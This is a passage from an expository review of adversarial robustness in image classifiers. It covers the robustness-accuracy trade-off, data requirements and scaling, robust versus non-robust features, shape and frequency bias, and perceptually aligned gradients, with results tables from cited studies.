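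Their argument is strong evidence against an unavoidable conflict on these test sets, but they acknowledge a limit. The proof concerns every image that a class could contain, but they could measure only the images in the collections. Images of different classes might lie closer together in the world than in these samples. The proof also gives no way to find the classifier, since nobody has a complete set of the possible images in each class.

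Yang and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. A standard network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, 96.66%.

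### Realistic changes and unrealistic ones

Stutz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change by whether the altered image could plausibly occur in the data. They describe the plausible images as a manifold, a surface with few dimensions inside the much larger space of all pixel combinations. A handwritten 8 can have a thicker stroke or a different slant and remain on the manifold. Adding faint speckle to the background, which is always black in the data, takes the image off the manifold.

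To test this with a manifold they knew exactly, they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and the nearest image on the manifold was nearly always the original. They also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by adjusting only these transformations. These examples were ordinary classification errors, and they became rarer as more training images improved the network's accuracy. Training on them increased accuracy on ordinary images, especially when there were few training images.

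Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues trained networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. For each training image, they tried ten random combinations and trained on the worst. Accuracy under the worst combination rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Whether robust training lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on the threat model.

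Even robustness to unrealistic changes need not reduce accuracy. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue that the best possible classifier would be less sensitive to changes that move an image off the manifold of realistic images than to changes along it. They find that weak robustness, this level of robustness and excessive robustness each affect accuracy differently.

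### How limited data creates a cost

Even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, learning it may take an unrealistic number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes an extreme case, a family of tasks in which a fully robust classifier always exists and a simple learner reaches 100% clean accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% on these tasks, barely better than guessing between two labels. The sign of one fragile feature is enough to determine the label, but classifying robustly requires a complicated rule that learners cannot infer from the examples.

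Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much more data robust generalization requires in a less extreme task. The two classes have opposite fixed patterns, each made of d values with a typical size of 1. Each input is its class's pattern plus random noise, with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d.

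In the task Schmidt and colleagues analysed, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses the example as the weights of a weighted sum, and over many values the noise mostly cancels. But the weights consist largely of noise, and an adversary can exploit every one of them. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. The classifier becomes robust once n reaches roughly a constant multiple of ε²√d, where d is the number of input values and ε is the most the adversary can change each one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. In this task, an input the size of an ImageNet image would need about seven times as many examples as one the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

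The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of image. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every input value is +1 or −1, much like the nearly black or white pixels of MNIST. A classifier for this task can first round each value to +1 or −1, which undoes any small change. It then needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy. This may be why robust training lowers accuracy so little on MNIST.

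These results explain why robustness needs more data, but not why training for it should lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels, and Raghunathan and colleagues used a small example to show how even correctly labeled examples can lower accuracy. Suppose the right answer always equals the first of two inputs and the second has no effect. A learner with no information about either input gives both a weight of zero. It is then given one correct example, in which both inputs and the answer are 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and a learner designed to keep weights small sets both to one half.

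The weight on the first input is now closer to its true value, but the weight on the second is wrong. If the second input varies much more than the first in ordinary data, the wrong weight adds more error than the improved one removes. With a variance of 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would determine both weights and remove the error.

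A network can also be too small to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, which forces a trade-off. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss in accuracy, since modern networks are large enough to memorise even random labels.

If limited data causes the drop in clean accuracy, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training matched the clean accuracy of standard training on their letters when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many images. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, and the drop appeared only as the training set grew. The experiments used different bounds and networks, and the real collections were too small to show what would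 happen with far more data.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Raghunathan and colleagues used a method called robust self-training. They first trained a standard network on the labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to label 500,000 more photographs. They then trained a robust network on both sets. They proved that, for simple linear problems, the method gains robustness without losing clean accuracy. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, under PGD attacks at 8/255.

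| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images also helped standard training, so the fair comparison is between networks that all had them. In that comparison, the drop in accuracy from adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the drop from TRADES shrank from 11.2 to 6.7.

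Later work replaced the extra photographs with images from diffusion models, which generate them by gradually removing noise. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that a better way of generating these images raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its best network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the results with a formula for the loss, which for images of perfect quality is

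L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for its training data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The largest run used 300 million generated images and produced the network with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. That clean accuracy is only about a percentage point below that of the standard network Salvatore and colleagues tested, though the best standard networks are now close to 100%.

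The trend supports the view that much of the original loss in accuracy came from limited data, but the fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the largest run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that substantial progress requires more efficient training methods and better network designs.

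### Attacks that change what people see

A study of human raters by Bartoldson and colleagues offers a reason for the predicted limit. The three raters and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the same attacked images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The other invalid images were too unclear to identify.

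Removing the invalid images, which no longer match their labels, raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Much of the apparent human error therefore came from these images.

RobustBench still counts the original label as the correct answer for these images. A classifier that gave the same answers as the raters would score about 90% on this set. To score much higher, it would have to keep calling an image a horse when people see something else. Near 90%, further gains in robust accuracy could make a network's answers less like people's.

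The exact ceiling is uncertain. The attack was designed to fool one network, and the raters might do worse against an attack designed to confuse them. The images were also hard to begin with, since the raters misidentified roughly a tenth of the unaltered versions. The match between the human estimate and the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far.

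The invalid images are consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 54 levels apart, but that distance is only between images in the collection. An attack that changes an image by up to 8 levels can produce an image outside the collection that people would put in a different class. The ideal classifier of Yang and colleagues would keep the original label for every image the attack can reach, so it would have perfect robust accuracy on the test set, but some of its labels would differ from the ones people would give.

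Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images, which would teach a network to give those images labels that no longer fit.

### Accuracy on new tasks

Clean accuracy on test images from the same collection is only one measure of what a network has learned. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on the house numbers of SVHN and then tested them on the handwritten digits of MNIST without further training. They also trained networks with Gaussian noise instead of an attack.

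| Training on SVHN | Accuracy on SVHN | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.72% | 53.98% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 95.40% | 75.99% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 93.31% | 77.26% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 90.02% | 69.25% |
| Noise, weakest | 95.36% | 74.65% |
| Noise, strongest | 90.68% | 58.20% |

The network trained at 8/255 was almost 5 points worse than the standard network on house numbers but 15 points better on handwritten digits. A smaller bound gave the best transfer and reduced accuracy on the original task only slightly. Weak noise gave nearly the same benefit, so most of the improvement did not depend on resistance to an adversary.

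Robust training also helped networks trained only on species labels locate birds in photographs. At the smallest bound, the share of images in which the network correctly identified both the species and the bird's position rose from 50.0% to 61.03%, while accuracy on species alone fell from 81.12% to 78.69%. Larger bounds reduced the gain, which almost disappeared at the largest.

A bound that is too large can make transfer worse. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, a bound of 0.1 raised accuracy from 75.14% to 82.41%. A bound of 0.3 lowered it to 73.99%, while noise training at the corresponding strength reached 81.22%.

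## Which image features robust networks rely on

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that standard networks get some of their accuracy from brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, robust training should make networks rely on different features to classify images. Researchers have described this change in terms of brittleness, shape and texture, and coarse and fine detail.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

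Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how blue or how furry it is. They scale each feature so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data, and they consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

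E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the strong feature is robustly useful, and the average of the weak features is useful but non-robust. Standard training leads a model to rely on the average because it predicts the label slightly better, but adversarial training heavily penalises relying on it.

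Human perception enters these definitions only through the choice of permitted changes, so even a photograph's average colour can count as a robust feature.

### Training on robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network becomes robust if its training images contain only robust features. They built such a collection from CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a network with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5.
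2. For each training image, say a horse, they picked another at random, say a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the horse.
3. They labelled the result "horse".
4. They trained a new network on these images by standard training and tested it on ordinary test images.

The robust network computes its answer from the features in its last hidden layer. In the new image, those features match the horse. Everything else comes from a randomly chosen picture, so it should not help predict the label. As a control, the researchers built a second collection the same way, using a standard network.

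| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images built from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network gained some robustness even though its training included no attacks. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

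The gain is much smaller under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found robust accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ∞ bound of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 61.6% at the larger bound.

To find out why, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. If a perturbation that fools one network also changes the outputs of the other four, it has probably altered a predictive pattern they all learned. If the other outputs stay the same, the perturbation has exploited a quirk of one network. At 8/255, about 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained on "robust" images also clearly changed the other networks' outputs. The networks had therefore learned new non-robust features from images that were meant to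 contain none.

A training image does not determine which features a network will compute from it, so filtering the images cannot fully replace adversarial training. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest how robust and non-robust features could be entangled. In their account, a non-robust feature might still be meaningful because it responds to a small but telling part of something people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

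Adversarial training makes the features a network uses harder to alter. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changed the predictive patterns a CIFAR-10 network used. This perturbation averaged about 3 levels per pixel value for a standard network and 13 for an adversarially trained one.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs.

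1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. They took each training image, say a cat, chose a new label for it, and perturbed it within an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 so that the network would give the new label.
3. They stored the image under the new label. To people, it was still a cat, with the wrong label.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

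In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they replaced each label with the next one in the list, so all cats were labeled "deer". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet.

| Labels on the training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

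Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted labels are the harder test, because a network that learned what people see in those training images would label real cats as deer and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also predict the class of real photographs. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

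In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published objections, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also shift robust features slightly towards the new label. When labels are random, a network can learn from even a faint shift. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only features with proven robustness. It reached 23.5% accuracy on real images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the shifted-label set. The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% random-label result but not the 43.7% shifted-label result.

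Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images without the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace argued that the wrong labels pass on what the first network has learned, and that the result of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

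In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that features pass from one network to the other, but replied that this could help on real images only if the features were already useful. For example, a network that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog passes on a link between green backgrounds and frogs, and that link is often correct.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples whose perturbations contain almost nothing a new network can learn from. His attack pushes one network towards the new label while keeping the predictions of ten similar networks at the original label. At an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. He repeated the shifted-label experiment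 with these images. The new network classified only 2.5% of real images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, because it had learned to match what people see in the pictures to the shifted labels.

Nakkiran's result shows that some adversarial examples come from the quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled this out, and they answered that useful, non-robust features would remain even if such quirks were removed. Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest how common each kind of adversarial example is. At a perturbation bound of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on a standard network hardly changed the outputs of the four other networks. At 8/255, the usual bound for CIFAR-10, only 0.2% did, so ordinary attacks at that bound almost always alter predictive patterns that several networks share.

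Non-robust features may still be useful for little besides assigning labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on robust and non-robust CIFAR-10 images by four methods. Three of these use no labels; in one, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy obtained using the original images. With the least favourable method, robust images gave 79% of the original accuracy and non-robust images gave 31%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts for one kind of training. Such features are a poor candidate for what human vision uses, since people do much more with an image than label it.

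### Shape against texture

Robust features might be shapes, and non-robust features textures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same categories.

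shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four standard networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used design. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and its shape bias was 81%. The design could use shape, but ordinary training had not required it to.

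Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on texture without training it on repainted images. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on two collections of photographs and tested them on repainted versions. They counted only images whose originals the network had classified correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on repainted Caltech-256 | Accuracy on repainted Tiny ImageNet |
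|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.83% | 7.25% |
| Standard, deliberately underfitted | 9.75% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 1 level | 22.07% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 4 levels | 21.10% | 20.51% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8 levels | 19.75% | 18.81% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, smallest bound | 22.53% | 21.05% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, largest bound | 20.14% | 19.33% |

The underfitted network was about as accurate on ordinary photographs as the most robust networks, so lower accuracy alone does not explain the improvement. The improvement was large on Tiny ImageNet and small on Caltech-256, and all the networks still failed on more than three-quarters of the repainted images.

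Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, used the cue-conflict images themselves. Geirhos and others had already found that a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 bound shifted towards shape, and Gavrikov and colleagues extended the test to more network designs and to ℓ∞ bounds. Their score is the share of all cue-conflict images that a network labels by shape. It is stricter than the shape-bias ratio because answers that match neither cue lower it. On this score, people reach 77.55%.

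| ImageNet network | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 bound of 3 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.61% | 44.30% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.42% | 43.98% | 43.05% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 18.28% | 43.28% | 44.92% |
| XCiT-S12 (a transformer) | 25.55% | not tested | 46.80% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the three ResNets' scores, but all three stayed more than 30 points below people. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared bounds that gave about the same clean accuracy, the norm made little difference. The size of the bound mattered more, with larger bounds giving higher scores under both norms. Zhang and Zhu, by contrast, found most of the benefit at their smallest bounds and slightly lower accuracy at the largest. Heavy robust training makes a network worse at classifying in general, which may have offset any further shift towards shape in their test.

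Other kinds of training have a similar effect. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding noise, blur and colour distortion to the training images substantially reduces texture bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than networks trained on images that imitate how infant vision develops.

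The scores also depend on how prominent each cue is in the test images. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), the same standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% on the original images and 66.3% when a mask removed the texture outside the object's outline. Shrinking the images as well raised it to as much as 89.1%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that some textures contain recognisable shapes. The "bottle" texture of Geirhos and colleagues, for example, is a picture of many bottles. Comparing two networks on the same images is still informative, but a shape bias of 40% does not mean that a network bases 40% of its ordinary decisions on shape.

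*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that robust networks classify images more by shape than by texture, but that their hidden units mostly detect simple, low-level features that are not specific to either. A preference for shape in a network's answers therefore doesn't show that it has units that detect whole shapes.

### Coarse and fine detail

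We can also describe the features a network uses by their scale. Any image is a sum of wave-like patterns of light and dark, and the spatial frequency of each pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern can repeat at most 112 times across the width.

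Low frequencies account for most of the variation in ordinary photographs, which is a reason to expect adversarial training to favour them. Suppose a coarse pattern moves pixel values up and down by 40 levels and a fine one by 4. An adversary who can change each value by 8 levels can reverse the fine pattern but can reduce the coarse one by only a fifth. A network trained against that adversary gains little from using the fine pattern, even if the pattern predicts the class well.

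Gavrikov and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on many kinds of altered images, including some with one range of frequencies removed. The figures below are for ResNet-50, with the same bounds as before.

| Test images | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High frequencies only | 33.67% | 26.17% | 30.70% | 46.43% |
| Low frequencies only | 38.98% | 40.31% | 38.52% | 56.09% |
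| Altered contrast | 83.62% | 32.12% | 29.25% | 66.09% |
| Black silhouettes | 48.12% | 60.62% | 58.75% | 75.31% |
| Line drawings of edges | 23.75% | 25.62% | 25.62% | 87.12% |

Adversarial training made the network worse at recognising objects from fine detail, as the frequency account predicts, but hardly any better at recognising them from blurred images. The choice of norm made little difference to shape, but here an ℓ2 bound gave better results on low frequencies and an ℓ∞ bound gave better results on high ones.

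Accuracy fell most on images with altered contrast, by more than 50 points. The standard network had been better than people on these images, and the robust ones were much worse. Gavrikov and colleagues found that such images differ from ordinary photographs mainly at the lowest frequencies, so a network that depends on those frequencies would lose the most accuracy. The drop may also have a simpler cause. Lowering the contrast shrinks all the differences between pixels, and robust training teaches a network to ignore small differences.

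### The band people use

People recognise objects in photographs through a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide (the highest frequency is twice the lowest), from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found this band by adding noise to one narrow range of frequencies at a time and measuring how much recognition suffered. This technique, critical band masking, had already shown that people recognise letters through a single narrow band. Noise outside the band for objects, including noise at low frequencies, has little effect on people.

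The networks in the study were sensitive to noise over a band two to four times as wide as the human one. Adversarial training made them more robust to attacks but widened the band further, making them less like people in this respect.

Even so, networks that concentrated more on the human band tended to be more robust, which raised the possibility that using this band protects a network. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks that had gained some robustness without adversarial training. Earlier researchers had trained these networks to classify images while matching brain activity recorded from people viewing pictures. Each of the seven network designs matched a different region along the ventral stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Matching later regions gave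 more robustness than matching earlier ones.

Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on by attacking the network and measuring how the perturbations were spread across frequencies. Because an attack can change an image only by a limited amount, it should concentrate on the frequencies that affect the network most. They then compared each network's spread of perturbations with its gain in robustness.

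| Frequency range (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 does not show that relying on the human band causes robustness, so Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour particular bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only the chosen band was intact. Outside that band, they shifted the waves to random positions, which destroys recognisable structure but keeps the overall amount of detail. They trained five networks in each condition and checked that reliance had moved to the intended band.

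Networks biased toward the human band were less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger bias made them worse. Networks biased toward low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Networks biased toward both the human band and the lowest frequencies came closest to the profile of the brain-matched networks, but they were also less robust than ordinary ones. The low-frequency networks had shifted much further toward low frequencies than the brain-matched ones, yet their robustness improved only modestly. If low frequencies were the main cause of the brain-matched networks' robustness, the low-frequency networks should have improved at least as much.

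Shao and colleagues also found that scrambling only the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Most of the band-trained networks were no more similar to recorded brain activity than ordinary networks were. Training on a band affects which frequencies a network uses, but doesn't determine what information it takes from them. The researchers concluded that the brain-matched networks' preference for certain frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations.

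The experiment is good evidence against a simple frequency explanation for brain-matched networks. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, which produces far more robustness and might work differently. Changing the training images is also only one way to make a network rely on a particular frequency band. The brain contains cells tuned to many frequencies, even within a small region.

### What "changes strategy" means

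Gavrikov and colleagues' tests with silhouettes and line drawings help to distinguish reliance on shape from reliance on low frequencies. Both kinds of image show an object's shape without its texture, but low frequencies capture the large dark area of a silhouette well and mostly lose the thin lines of a drawing. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 11 to 12 points on silhouettes but by only 2 on line drawings. People recognised 87% of the line drawings, while the robust networks recognised about 26%.

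This pattern suggests that much of the shift towards shape measured by the cue-conflict test is a shift towards coarse outlines. Style transfer changes the surface of an object more than its overall form, so a network that ignores fine detail will give more shape answers. People can recognise a shape from its outline, its filled area or a few contours, mainly using a band of frequencies well above the lowest.

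Robust training makes a network rely on evidence that is harder to reverse with small changes to the pixels. That evidence includes more of an object's coarse shape and less of its fine texture. The experiments do not show that people use the same evidence, and the networks' wider frequency band and their failures on line drawings and altered contrast suggest that people do not use much of it.

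## Gradients that look meaningful to people

Tests of shape and spatial frequency measure what a network relies on across many images. The input gradient shows which changes to one particular image would affect the network most.

Let f_c(x) be the network's score for class c on image x. The input gradient, ∇ₓ f_c(x), contains the rate at which the score changes as each value in the image increases. A very small change to the image proportional to this gradient raises the score more than any other change of the same ℓ2 size. Researchers also use the gradient of the loss for a given label, as PGD does.

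The input gradient for a class is perceptually aligned if changing the image in that direction makes it look more like that class to people. Srinivas and colleagues point out that researchers also use the term for a weaker property, which is that a picture of the gradient highlights the parts of the image people consider relevant. A gradient can have the weaker property without the stronger one. For example, if the gradient for "cat" traces the outline of a dog in a photograph, adding it to the photograph may only sharpen the dog.

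### Noise and outlines

In experiments they described as exploratory, Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks as pictures, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would pick out.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edge there, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin-B (a vision transformer) and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. The standard network therefore tended to be more sensitive in flat areas of a photograph than at edges, although it classified more photographs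 correctly (84.2% against 77.2%).

The pattern extends to other tasks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose and mouth. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) reports perceptually aligned gradients in networks that label every pixel of a photograph.

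### Making images with a single classifier

Tsipras and colleagues also changed images along the gradient by much more than the bound used in training. With a standard network, the changed images looked like noisy copies of the originals, but with a robust network they often looked like members of another class.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used these gradients to generate images. They used a robust ResNet-50 trained only to classify and kept its weights fixed. For a chosen class, they computed the mean and covariance of its real images and drew a random seed image from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. The seed has roughly the right colours but no clear object. They then ran PGD from the seed with a large ℓ2 bound, but each step lowered the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for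 the correct one, as an attack would.

This procedure produced recognisable objects from many ImageNet classes, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate. Similar procedures that started from an existing image instead of a random seed filled in missing regions of damaged photographs and turned sketches of animals into something like photographs.

The robust classifier's images scored better than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one of the two usual measures of image quality and worse on the other. The Inception Score is high when another network labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary. The robust classifier scored 259.0, BigGAN 233.1 and real photographs 331.9. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest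 that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other networks. A high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that people would find the images convincing.

The gradient can only add features the network has learned to use. One ℓ∞-robust network trained to tell horses from zebras relied on the background, so following its gradient changed the background instead of the animal.

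The starting image also matters, because the seeds and photographs in the earlier experiments supplied some of the structure that people saw in the results. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced only noise for all ten classes. One with 60.04% produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71.07% also produced a recognisable deer.

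### Other routes to robustness

Aligned gradients might come from adversarial training in particular, since its attacks follow gradients at every step. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* by applying randomized smoothing to an ImageNet ResNet-50. They altered photographs to raise the smoothed network's score for a randomly chosen class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. They limited the changes to an ℓ2 norm of 40, equivalent to shifting every pixel value by about 26 levels.

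The altered photographs took on visible features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, whereas a standard network produced only grain. Images made from random seeds were recognisable but often incoherent, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. With noise of σ = 1, the procedure tended to produce one whole object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture.

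A third method also produces aligned gradients, so they are not unique to training on attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B only on unaltered photographs, with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.2% for adversarial training, and its gradients had the same correlation with edges (0.56) as those of the adversarially trained model.

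Gradients that look meaningful also appear in networks with little robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at bounds of 1 to 8 levels, and even at the smallest bounds, the gradients followed the object in the image. When they attacked the networks with a bound of 32 levels, the attacked images often resembled another class. For example, a cat came to look like a dog, and a frog like a deer.

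The network trained at 1 level had only 4.53% accuracy under attack at 8 levels, the usual bound. Sandoval-Segura takes this to mean that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. However, the same network had 34.33% accuracy at 4 levels, where the standard network had 0.01%. The experiment therefore shows that a network can have aligned gradients without strong robustness, but not without any robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) puts training at a small bound to practical use, generating images with a classifier that keeps most of its accuracy.

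### Training for aligned gradients

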